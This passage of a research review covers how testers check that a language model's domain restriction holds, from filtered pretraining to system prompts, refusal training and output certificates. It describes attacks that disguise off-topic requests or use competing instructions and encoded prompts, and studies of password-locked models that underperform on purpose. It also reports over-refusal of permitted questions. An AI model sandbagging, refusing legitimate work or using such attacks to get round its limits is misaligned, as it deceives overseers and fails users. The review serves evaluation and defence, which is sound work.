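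Open questions can be guessable too. Rathi and Radford asked one of their filtered models whether lung cancer can be cured. It answered yes, which would have earned full marks from a marker who checked only that part, but it then recommended regular lung cleaning and keeping the lung out of sunlight.

### Near and far subjects

Testers can't tell from one target task where a restriction ends, so they add tasks at increasing distances from the target domain. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the target and biology as the nearest retained subject, with other sciences and the humanities further away. They measured next-token loss on medical articles from PubMed, biology preprints from bioRxiv, and papers from arXiv and the philosophy archive PhilPapers. For multiple-choice questions, they used the two medical exams and the general exam MMLU, which they divided into medicine, biology, other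 science subjects and everything else.

The tester has to know exactly where the developer drew the boundary. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology. It excludes psychiatry, epidemiology, public health and pregnancy, although most doctors would count these as medicine. If a tester put questions about depression in the medical set, the filtered model might answer some of them, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the filter had failed.

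Subjects that straddle the boundary cause the opposite mistake when they end up in the retained set. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) also used medicine and biology. They filtered out medical documents and, throughout pretraining, added occasional training steps that raised the model's loss on the most medical of them. From their biology text they excluded eight bioRxiv subjects close to medicine, including immunology, neuroscience and cancer biology, and kept the other 18. They also left MMLU's questions on nutrition, human aging and human sexuality out of every group. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their set of harmless biology questions because these topics overlap with WMDP-Bio. Without such exclusions, a fall in the "biology" score might only reflect the intended loss of immunology knowledge.

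Tasks close to the restricted domain show how precisely a restriction separates the target from related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, which had about a billion parameters, document filtering alone raised the loss on correct answers by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for the other subjects. Biology suffered partly because its questions draw on some of the same knowledge as the medical ones. Glarou and Jaggi also set the filter to catch 99 percent of medical documents, and at that setting only 45 percent of the documents it removed were medical. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly lowered accuracy in biology and had no effect on more distant subjects.

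Tasks far from the missing domain mainly help detect general degradation. If a model trained without medical text also does worse than its twin in history and physics, its low medical score may have little to do with the missing text.

For a model restricted to a single domain, a task's distance from that domain also affects what a quick recovery means. If a car dealer's model learns to answer questions about motorcycle maintenance after 50 examples, its knowledge of cars could explain the speed. If it learns to write French verse after 50 examples, that knowledge can't explain the speed, and the model probably learned French during broad pretraining and kept it despite the restriction. Far tasks are therefore better for finding hidden skills, while near tasks show how much the permitted domain helps someone extend the model.

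### Facts, skills and the parts of skills

A model can lose the facts of a subject and keep the skills that people use in it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their filter looks for text about medical knowledge, whereas ideally it would remove whatever text makes a model better at medicine. For example, a model might learn to reason from symptoms to causes by reading car-repair manuals, which no medical filter would remove. A tester should therefore include tasks that test facts and tasks that test skills. "Which vitamin prevents scurvy?" tests a fact. To test diagnostic reasoning separately, the tester can describe a patient, supply the relevant medical facts in the prompt, and ask for the most likely cause.

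Tendencies, such as a readiness to produce toxic text, are poor out-of-domain tasks for testing a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues note that other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes less robust to certain attacks than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies that a model can show without specific knowledge.

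Skills also differ in whether the model already has the parts they require. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied this with small networks and an artificial task. Each input is a string of zeros and ones that starts with a few control bits indicating which subtask to perform. The network must find the parity of the bits at certain positions in the rest of the string, meaning whether the number of ones there is odd or even.

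In the main experiment, each of four basic subtasks used a different set of 4 positions out of 64. A composite subtask was to compute the parity of all 16 positions. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five subtasks, and 27 of them learned the composite one within two billion samples, most in fewer than 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite subtask alone, and none learned it within two billion samples.

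The broad training probably helped because the composite can be built from the basic subtasks. For example, if the four groups have parities 1, 0, 1 and 1, the total is odd because three groups are odd. A network that has learned the basic subtasks only has to combine four bits. A network trained on the composite alone has to find all 16 positions out of 64. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose them, compared with 635,376 ways to choose 4. Partial progress doesn't help either, since knowing 15 of the 16 bits gives no information about the parity. Michaud and colleagues also found that networks with two hidden layers learned the composite more often and much faster than networks with one. This fits the explanation, because a second layer can combine what the first has computed.

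They call the task fairly contrived and point out that many narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, don't need broad training on general text. So although the experiment shows that a network's other skills can determine whether it learns a new one at all, it doesn't show that a language model needs broad training for any particular skill.

Before using a task, testers can break it into parts to see which ones the model can already do. For example, working out a student's weighted average grade is outside the domain of a model restricted to bookkeeping, but it needs only arithmetic and reading a table, which the model already does. Learning it quickly would be weak evidence of a hidden skill. Learning to read sheet music quickly would be stronger evidence, because sheet music uses symbols and rules that bookkeeping doesn't teach. When a restricted model fails a task with several parts,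 the tester should also test the parts separately, because one missing part can make the model look ignorant of the whole subject.

Shared parts also make skills hard to remove. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of subtasks, each with three basic subtasks and a composite. They then tried to keep one composite and remove the other by deleting neurons (pruning), starting with those that mattered least to the composite they wanted to keep. Even when they pruned as far as they could without losing the wanted composite for good, a little further training often restored some performance on the unwanted one. How much came back depended on the network's random seed, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted skill completely. When they trained the network on the wanted composite before pruning, with a penalty that pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero, they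 couldn't recover the unwanted composite at any level of pruning.

They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, to specialize it in Python. After moderate further training, deleting random components worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python, so their method evidently didn't find a separate set of "Python neurons". They tested the pruned models only on Python, so we don't know which other skills survived. A test of such a model should include JavaScript as well as, say, French. JavaScript is more likely to survive because it shares more with Python.

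### Fragments that a filter misses

A model can also learn an out-of-domain task from small amounts of target-domain text in its restricted training data. In the classic case, from 2019, GPT-2 learned basic French from French passages in English documents. Rathi and Radford quote an example in which an English speaker says a single sentence in French. Anyone who believed that GPT-2 was trained only on English would have wrongly concluded that it had learned French without seeing any. A language model called talkie likewise has knowledge of some events after the cutoff date of its training text.

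Such fragments are common. Rathi and Radford's token classifier flagged at least one medical token in about 77 percent of their documents, while their document classifier labelled 18 percent as medical. At least 59 percent of the documents would therefore pass the document filter with some tokens flagged as medical, although some of those flags will be errors. Whole medical documents get through as well. Glarou and Jaggi calculate that 15 percent of medical documents would have stayed in their training text if they had used the threshold that best balanced missed documents against false alarms, so they chose the stricter setting that removed so much other text.

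French is a poor test for a model trained on English web pages, because those pages are full of French quotations, menus and names. An invented language wouldn't appear in the training text, but the unrestricted twin wouldn't know it either. A practical compromise is a language or subject with distinctive vocabulary, so that the tester can search the retained text for those words and count what got through the filter. If the filtered model then does better than chance, the count helps the tester judge whether leakage could be the reason.

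### Accuracy, loss or graded answers

The choice of measure matters most for small models, because accuracy doesn't reflect improvements that leave the model's answer unchanged. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05 and a wrong one 0.40. After some training, the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.20 and that of the wrong one stays at 0.40. The model still gives the wrong answer, so its accuracy hasn't changed, but its loss on the correct answer has fallen from 3.0 to 1.6.

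Glarou and Jaggi used this loss for models of 113 million to about a billion parameters. They showed the model a question without answer options and measured its loss on the tokens of the correct answer. To smooth out fluctuations, they averaged the loss over four versions of the model saved during the last tenth of pretraining. Even in their smallest models, document filtering raised the loss by 1.39 on medical questions and 0.49 on biology questions. Rathi and Radford, who measured accuracy, got no signal from it in their smaller models.

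Loss is hard to interpret without a twin or a never-taught reference because, unlike four-option accuracy, it has no fixed value that corresponds to guessing. A model also gets a high loss if it would have given the right answer in different words.

A high loss may also be easy to reverse, so the loss before fine-tuning may not show how durable a restriction is. Glarou and Jaggi compared two versions of their method that differed only in whether the suppression steps shared the optimizer's running statistics with ordinary training. In their smallest models, one version raised the loss on medical articles by 11.0 and the other by 0.5, but both took about the same amount of fine-tuning to undo.

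Free-response questions come closest to ordinary use, since the model has to produce the answer itself. Rathi and Radford gave their largest models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers separately for relevance, coherence and correctness. According to the text of their paper, token-filtered models are 10 times less correct than unfiltered ones and 4 times less relevant and coherent. A figure caption for the same results gives a factor of up to 20 for correctness and 3 for the other two. The exact size of the effect is unclear, but in both sets of figures correctness fell much more than relevance or coherence.

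Grading fluency and correctness separately is useful because a wrong answer can be fluent. One filtered model blamed botulism, a form of food poisoning, on bullying and social media. Another, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, answered that a cold is a lack of heat. A single overall grade would have hidden that these models could still write sentences and mainly lacked medical knowledge.

Free-response grading is only useful if a model can hold a basic conversation, and many small models can't. So Rathi and Radford also graded answers to general instructions similar in form to the health questions. The filtered models did about as well on these as the unfiltered model, so poor conversational ability doesn't explain their bad medical answers. For models well below a billion parameters, loss on the correct answer is probably the best main measure. For larger models, accuracy and graded answers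 are easier to interpret, though loss still helps track small gains during fine-tuning.

### Candidate tasks for a model without medicine

The table applies these criteria to a model like Rathi and Radford's largest, which has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on educational web pages with the medical tokens removed. Its unrestricted counterpart was trained on the same pages in full. Rathi and Radford did not test the tasks marked "drop", so those labels are predictions based on the criteria.

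| Task | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss on medical articles | Keep | It gives a signal at any model size, but the filter acts directly on this loss, so the tester needs question tasks as well. |
| Four-option medical exam questions | Keep, after removing those that models can answer from the options alone | The filtered model starts near chance and the twin does clearly better. |
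| Loss on the correct answers to the same questions | Keep | It registers partial gains that accuracy misses. |
| Open health questions, graded for correctness | Keep | The model has to produce the answer itself. General instructions in a similar form serve as a control. |
| Yes-or-no health questions | Drop | A model can often guess "yes" correctly without knowing any medicine. |
| Questions on psychiatry or public health | Drop | The developer chose to keep these subjects, so a good score would not show a leak. |
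| Calculating a dose from a rule given in the prompt | Drop | It needs only reading and arithmetic, which the filter did not target. |
| Writing Python programs | Drop | The twin probably programs too badly to serve as a ceiling. |
| Biology exam questions | Keep as a near control | A small fall is likely. A large one would mean that the filter removed too much. |
| Physics and history exam questions | Keep as far controls | A fall here would suggest general degradation. |

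## How much can prompting alone bring out?

Prompting needs less access than any other test of a restriction, since the tester only sends messages to the model. It leaves the weights unchanged, so any skill that appears must come from the existing weights or the prompt. If a restricted model writes a working Python program after a plain request, it could already program. The tester learns much less from a failure, because a different prompt might have worked.

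### Plain requests and disguised ones

The mildest test is to ask for the out-of-domain task directly. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) did this with assistants restricted only by a system prompt. They turned each language model into 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each system prompt listed allowed and forbidden requests, rules for resisting manipulation, a standard reply to off-topic questions, and examples of refusals. The off-topic questions were 3,351 items from MMLU, a general exam. Each assistant also got 50 questions that it should answer.

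They then had a Llama model rewrite every off-topic question to look like part of the assistant's job without changing what was being asked. A second model classified 98.6 percent of the rewritten questions as keeping their original content. This attack needs only a chat window and a rewriting model. It makes one attempt per question and succeeds if the assistant doesn't refuse.

| Model | On-topic questions accepted (%) | Plain off-topic questions refused (%) | Disguised off-topic questions refused (%) |
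|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 100 | 70 | 4 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99 | 99 | 29 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73 | 100 | 76 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 98 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 8 | 78 |

Across the twelve open-weight models in the main comparison, average refusal fell from about 70 percent for plain questions to 26 percent for disguised ones. The paper's introduction gives a failure rate of only 12 percent for plain questions, which doesn't match these results. Mistral did best among the twelve, partly because it refused a lot in general, including 27 percent of the questions it should have answered. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the leading models of 2025, resisted the disguise almost completely, but ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 gave a coding answer after a further rewrite.

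Claude 3.5 Haiku refused far more disguised questions than plain ones, so a tester who tried only disguised questions would have missed how weak the restriction was. Translating the disguised questions into Hindi didn't help either. Qwen-3 (235B) refused 62 percent of them in Hindi and 29 percent in English.

When Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the system prompt after the user's message, the share of disguised questions that Llama 3.3 refused rose from 4 to 85 percent, and the model still accepted 98 percent of on-topic questions. The same reminder made Gemma-3 (27B) reject most on-topic questions. A refusal rate therefore applies only to the model and system prompt tested.

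Earlier messages in a conversation also affect whether a model refuses. In one experiment, an assistant for human-resources questions answered a disguised off-topic question and then received another off-topic question, either plain or disguised. Llama 3.3's refusal rate fell from almost 100 percent to 53 percent for plain questions and from 69 percent to 3 percent for disguised ones. Mistral kept refusing plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 93 percent to 29 percent. Testers should therefore start a new conversation for each attempt and test long conversations separately.

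System prompts can be even weaker restrictions in models that also process images. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that such models refused between 0 and 3 percent of off-topic questions in some settings where the system prompt was the only restriction.

### Worked examples can teach as well as elicit

Putting solved problems in the prompt is a stronger test. The examples can show a model what kind of answer the tester wants, which helps if the model already has the skill. They can also teach it the skill, as fine-tuning can.

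*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) shows how much examples can teach a model whose training data almost certainly contained no computer programs. The model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, the collection of web pages, including code, that Rathi and Radford first used.

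Levine and colleagues tested a series of such pairs, at different scales, on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems. The prompt included randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct.

The models trained on old text did far worse than their twins, but they solved some problems, and their scores rose slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct programs were either one-liners, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to programs in the prompt. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the decoder. The model copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

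Levine and colleagues think that this solution suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but 100 attempts leave a lot of room for luck. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

probability of at least one success in 100 attempts = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If p is 1 percent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63 percent. If a model copies the encoder and makes one random change, and one change in 50 is right, that chance is 87 percent. The success rate per attempt would show whether the minus sign was the model's usual answer or a rare accident. A score based on 100 attempts also depends on being able to recognise the correct program. HumanEval has automatic tests for this, but a user who can't program may have no way to choose among 100 candidates.

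The examples in the prompt mostly show the modern twin what format to use, but talkie has to learn Python from them. Talkie's score therefore estimates how much a model that reads English well but has never seen code can learn from a few functions. That score can serve as a rough baseline for a model that was never taught to program. If a developer claims that a model can't program, but it does much better than talkie with the same examples and number of attempts, the extra success probably comes from code it saw in training.

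The comparison is rough because talkie lacks much more than code. Its twin also did better on standard tests of knowledge, although removing questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from the subjects that old books cover and from errors in the scanned text. They found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. But talkie performed about as well as its twin on language understanding and numeracy, so general weakness probably explains little of the programming gap.

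Some modern text also got past the filter. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These examples don't involve programming, but because the filter missed them, researchers should search the training text for programming terms before treating talkie as a model trained without any code.

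### Controls for examples and reference text

Levine and colleagues don't report runs with shuffled or irrelevant examples, which would help show what the examples contributed. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a restricted model can already program. Four checks would help:

- Vary the number of examples. If the score jumps after one example and then levels off, the model probably had the skill already. If it keeps rising as the tester adds examples, the model is probably learning from them. A very simple rule can be learned from one example, so this check works best alongside a never-taught reference.
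- Replace the examples with solved problems on another subject, in the same layout and at the same length. If the score rises just as much, the original examples taught no Python. They may only have shown the layout or made refusal less likely.
- Pair each task description with the wrong program. If the model still solves new problems, it didn't learn from the prompt how descriptions correspond to programs. It could still have picked up some Python syntax, though. A fall in the score is harder to interpret, since a skilled model might imitate the mismatch.
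- Compare every correct program with the text of the prompt, and count near-copies separately. For talkie, this would put the decoder in a different group from a program that adds two inputs.

Including reference text in the prompt makes the same problem worse, because the model may only have to find the answer in the text. To test for medical knowledge, the tester should compare the restricted model with a model that was never taught medicine and gets the same text. If the concern is misuse, the result matters even if the restricted model had no medical knowledge, because an attacker can look things up too. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered biology models with reference text for this reason.

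### Refusal training against adversarial prompts

A model trained to refuse should be harder to talk out of its restriction than one restricted by a system prompt. Yunis and colleagues call the goal scoping and define it as a function that answers relevant queries normally and returns a special rejection symbol for all others. Scoping has to reject almost everything a user could ask, whereas refusal training for safety, they point out, usually covers a small set of forbidden requests.

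They trained on 2,048 prompts that the model should accept and 2,048 that it should reject, mostly from a public collection of language tasks. Besides a system prompt, they tried fine-tuning on refusals, direct preference optimization, circuit breaking, and fine-tuning followed by circuit breaking. They also trained a small classifier that uses the unmodified model's activations to accept or reject each request. All the trained methods also used the system prompt.

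The table gives refusal rates for Mistral 7B in two experiments. In the first, the model was meant to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising and judging a review's sentiment, and the rejected prompts in training came from mathematics and program execution. The second swapped the two groups. In both, the unseen requests were general instructions and question answering, which appeared in neither training set.

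| Method | Wanted requests refused (%), first / second experiment | Unwanted requests of kinds seen in training refused (%) | Unwanted requests of unseen kinds refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10 / 16 | 70 / 33 | 42 / 28 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 / 0 | 95 / 99 | 28 / 52 |
| Preference optimization | 1 / 1 | 100 / 100 | 54 / 78 |
| Circuit breaking | 10 / 16 | 100 / 100 | 79 / 96 |
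| Fine-tuning, then circuit breaking | 7 / 26 | 100 / 100 | 54 / 64 |
| Classifier | 19 / 4 | 100 / 100 | 91 / 93 |

Every trained method refused at least 95 percent of the unwanted requests it had been trained on, but refusal rates for unseen kinds varied widely. In the first experiment, the fine-tuned model refused unseen kinds less often than the model with only the system prompt. The standard deviation of these rates across kinds of request was as high as 28 points, so small differences between methods mean little.

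Variety in the training data made a large difference. In a separate experiment, Yunis and colleagues kept the number of rejected prompts at 2,048 but increased the number of kinds of task they came from. Circuit breaking did better than fine-tuning when there were few kinds, but fine-tuning was much stronger when there were many. The number of prompts mattered less, and some methods worked with as few as 128. A tester should therefore find out which kinds of request the developer trained on and then test other kinds.

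Yunis and colleagues also ran seven attacks on restricted versions of Mistral 7B. The attacker could edit only the user's message and had no access to the system prompt or the weights. Six attacks used a fixed format:

- a competing instruction that imitates a system prompt
- a request written in an encoded form
- a solved example before the request
- an on-topic exchange before the request
- an on-topic exchange combined with a competing instruction
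- a ready-made opening for the reply.

In the seventh, another language model rewrote the request repeatedly, using the restricted model's replies to choose which versions to develop. This automated search ran for only two rounds and made two new versions of each prompt, so a search from one starting prompt would make only about six attempts.

The system prompt and plain fine-tuning held up poorly, and preference optimization had many failures. The classifier was strong, including against the search in one experiment, but it tended to refuse requests it should have allowed. Circuit breaking, alone or after fine-tuning, gave the best balance, though Yunis and colleagues say no method came close to perfect. They ran the search on only 10 prompts per kind of task because it takes a lot of compute. Even if the model refused all ten, the search could still succeed on up to 26 percent of such prompts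 (at 95 percent confidence).

Comparing the models' activations before and after training suggested a reason. Fine-tuning and preference optimization mainly changed how the model represented the end of a prompt, while circuit breaking changed how it represented the whole prompt. Yunis and colleagues suspect that an attack can more easily get around a change at the end, but they didn't test this directly.

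All these results concern refusal and don't show whether the model lost any skill. For most methods, the researchers counted a reply as a refusal if its first 30 characters contained a word or phrase such as "cannot" or "sorry". Circuit breaking often makes a model repeat the same few words, so they counted such repetition as refusal too. One of these models, asked to write a letter to its younger self, produced a string of repeated words. The restriction worked, but the output doesn't show whether the model could still write a letter under other conditions.

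The encoded requests caused the opposite problem. They seemed to get past every method, but the replies were mostly stock phrases or invalid code, so the model hadn't done the task even though it hadn't refused. A tester looking for hidden skills has to grade the answers that get through and compare them with the unrestricted twin's answers to the same prompts.

Delcourt, Baek and colleagues repeated part of this work with two small Llama 3.2 models, which they tried to restrict to science and technology questions. System prompts were again unreliable, and simple classifiers on the models' activations identified a question's subject more than 90 percent of the time. But the unrestricted models scored only 33 and 48 percent on the science questions and about the same on other subjects. Guessing among the four answer options would score 25 percent, so the smaller model's off-topic score could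 fall only about eight points before reaching chance.

### A limit that holds for every prompt

A search leaves most possible prompts untried, however long it runs. Emde and colleagues designed an output check that compares a general model L with a guide model G trained only on in-domain text. Its mathematical bound covers every possible prompt, including those a search would miss.

The bound applies to one particular answer y. For an answer of N tokens and a threshold k, the check releases y only if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y). No prompt x can raise the chance of releasing y in one attempt above this limit, because the check blocks y whenever L(y|x) exceeds it. With up to T attempts, the total chance is at most T times the limit.

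For example, suppose an off-topic answer has 50 tokens and G gives each one a probability of 0.01. With k = 2 and T = 1, the bound is (4 × 0.01)⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁰. Any particular text of that length is unlikely, so a fairer measure is the ratio between this bound and another model's probability of producing the same answer. A model that gave each token a probability of 0.1 would produce it with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, which is 20 orders of magnitude higher. In their medical experiment, Emde and colleagues found a median ratio of about 24 orders of magnitude for off-topic answers. They calculated L's probability with ordinary prompts, so the advantage over L would be larger if L were under attack.

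The bound applies to each answer separately, but a user who wants a Python program will accept any version that works. If there are a million versions and each has a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bound on getting any one of them rises to 10⁻⁴. Nobody can list all the forbidden answers and add up their bounds, so Emde and colleagues report the largest bound in a sample of off-topic texts and call it the domain certificate. A forbidden answer outside the sample could have a higher bound.

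Tighter certificates block more good answers. In the medical experiment, L was Llama 3 8B, and G was a model with 184 million parameters trained from scratch on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. With a certificate of 10⁻⁵, the system wrongly rejected 15 percent of in-domain answers, and its score on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, fell from 73.4 to 66.7 percent. At 10⁻¹⁰, the score was 47.7 percent. Emde and colleagues suggest that a service with 10 requests per second might use a certificate of about 10⁻⁹, which would put the score between 47.7 and 66.7 percent. Deploying G alone would avoid the rejections, but its answers are much worse than L's.

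The certificate is only useful if G gives low probabilities to off-topic answers, which it may not do when an answer is short. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that says "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. The answer would suit a tax question, and G does not take the prompt as input, so the answer may pass the check. An attacker could also try to make L include text that has a high probability under G. Emde and colleagues think this is unlikely to produce a coherent harmful answer, since G was not trained on such content.

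The bound doesn't depend on L, so it would be the same whether L was highly skilled at programming or had been trained on no code. If a customer fine-tuned L on Python and the provider kept running the check with the original G, the bound would still hold for the system's outputs, but it wouldn't show what the fine-tuned weights could do. To find that out, a tester has to run L without the check.

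## How few training examples bring back a withheld skill?

A tester who can fine-tune a restricted model may be able to bring out a withheld skill by training on a few solved problems, without having to find the right prompt. If ten solved Python exercises change nothing, the model may have no Python skill to bring out, or ten exercises may be too few. To find out which, the tester can run the same training on a positive control, a model that is known to have the skill but withholds it. If the training fails there too, its failure on the restricted model is only weak evidence that the skill is missing.

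### Locking a skill behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built controls of this kind in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. To lock programming, they fine-tuned a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters to give good solutions when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate the poor solutions of a much weaker model, Pythia-1B. Most of the prompts paired with poor solutions contained a wrong password, presumably so that the model would learn the exact phrase. The password was an ordinary instruction to read the problem carefully. It gives no help with programming, so a model that writes good code after reading it must already have the skill.

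The researchers locked models on four main tasks: 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 faulty programs whose mistakes the model had to explain, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They set aside 30 percent of each collection for trying to restore the skill without the password, and 20 percent for testing. They used the locked model's score with the password as the ceiling.

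### From one demonstration to several hundred

A demonstration is a problem paired with a good answer, and GPT-4 generated the answers for programming. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 worked little better than four. Training repeatedly on the same few examples gave the best results. Restoring performance on the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a single-letter answer gives the model less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

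The trained models came close to the ceiling on every task except explaining mistakes, where the reference explanations differed from what the model could easily write. When Greenblatt and colleagues used explanations from their own strongest model as demonstrations instead, the score came very close to the ceiling. The shortfall came from the original demonstrations, but a tester without the password might have mistaken it for the limit of the model's ability.

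Poor demonstrations cause a similar problem. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below the ceiling, however many answers they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A model that is more capable than the one that wrote the demonstrations may learn to match them without showing the rest of its skill.

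*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of them password-locked, and another team tried to identify the locked ones. The locked models, named Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters that imitated a Llama model with 8 billion. A single correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore either model's withheld performance on that task.

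The training sometimes did more than undo the lock. On a set of computer-security puzzles, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. Models with no lock improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and most models reached nearly perfect scores at tic-tac-toe after seeing one game. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. A large gain from one example therefore does not prove that a model had a hidden skill, although most tasks require more than repeating a fixed sequence of moves.

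### Demonstrations in one subject can unlock another

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one part of a task and tested them on the rest. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics almost completely restored performance in the others. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of either skill helped restore the other. Recovery varied more across MMLU subjects. Demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked the others even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

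This transfer can distinguish recovering a skill from learning it, as Deeb and Roger's split does for facts. If training on algebra restores a model's ability to program, the model can't have learned to program from the algebra.

A lack of transfer is harder to interpret. Cedar withheld its abilities on many tasks, and training on one of them usually raised its scores on others. Oak underperformed only on the security puzzles, and Taylor and colleagues found that training on other tasks didn't reliably expose such a narrow lock. Training the models not to refuse requests also failed to raise either locked model's scores, because both gave plausible wrong answers to the test questions rather than refusing them.

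### When the tester can only mark answers

Sometimes nobody can write a good demonstration, but a program can still check whether an answer is right. Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning for this case, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one version, called expert iteration, the locked model wrote 640 answers, and the researchers trained it on the best 64. They repeated this 50 times.

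Expert iteration and a related method recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes. They did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that the imitation rarely reached a correct solution. If a locked model solves one problem in 1,000, more than half of the batches of 640 answers will contain no correct answer, and in those batches all 64 answers chosen for training will be wrong. Reinforcement learning would also have nothing to reward in a restricted model that refuses every request, even if the model's skill were intact.

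Training first on a few medium-quality demonstrations helped a great deal. When a model is trained only on such demonstrations, their quality limits the performance it shows. Here they only have to raise the success rate enough for the later training with rewards to work.

### A thin layer over an intact skill

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) argue that so little training can be enough because fine-tuning usually adds only a thin wrapper over an intact skill.

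Jain and colleagues tested this with tasks simple enough to trace inside a network. In one, they trained a small model to count how often letters such as *a* occur in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could answer correctly by counting *a* as before and adding one. They also used Tracr, a tool that writes a chosen program directly into a model's weights, so that they knew exactly how the original model counted.

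After fine-tuning, the first model no longer gave the count of *a*, but a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could usually still recover it. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the model count *a* well again and made it worse at counting *b*, so those neurons seem to have been the wrapper. When the model had hardly practised counting *b* during pretraining and was fine-tuned at a higher learning rate, the count of *a* was harder to recover, so fine-tuning can also damage the underlying skill.

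Jain and colleagues then trained the models to count *a* again. Their abstract says the old skill returns after "only a few gradient steps". In the counting experiment, it took between 100 and 1,000 steps when the original training had covered *b* heavily, and about 3,000 when it had covered *b* very little. A comparison model that had originally learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate to learn *a*. Earlier training on *a* therefore sped up relearning a lot in some cases and modestly in others.

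Jain and colleagues repeated the test on small models that write children's stories. These models had learned to include plot twists, and the researchers fine-tuned them to leave twists out. After 30 steps of training to include twists again, between 44 and 88 percent of their stories had one, compared with 31 percent for a control model whose pretraining had contained no twists. After 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81 percent. Nearly all these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each rests on about 16 stories, so some of the differences could be chance. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

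These experiments used tiny models and artificial or very simple tasks. They show that fine-tuning can hide a skill without removing it, which fits the results with locked models, but they can't show how often this happens in a commercial system.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning on the same locks

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues compared ways of bringing out hidden skills. They tested ordinary password-locked models and a kind that is harder to unlock, to which they added circuit breaking so that the model's activations also differ when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning brought out the hidden knowledge, but activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's activations, did not. On programming, only fine-tuning worked. The researchers therefore recommend fine-tuning.

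In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) revise the earlier conclusion about steering. Their method, grafting, sets the activations along one direction at five selected layers to the values they have when the model is unlocked, rather than adding a vector. Grafting recovered 94 to 101 percent of the performance gap on multiple-choice questions in eleven locked models. It also worked on three models specialised in programming, but recovered only 39 percent in a general one. It needs a few examples of the model behaving honestly, which a tester may not have. Grafting failed on circuit-broken models, where it seemed to work if Le and colleagues scored only the answer letter, but the models often produced incoherent text.

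Fine-tuning isn't always reliable either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on Hofstätter and colleagues' Mistral models. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five trials for methods that involved training or noise. The models had learned to answer wrongly without the password, so they could score below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

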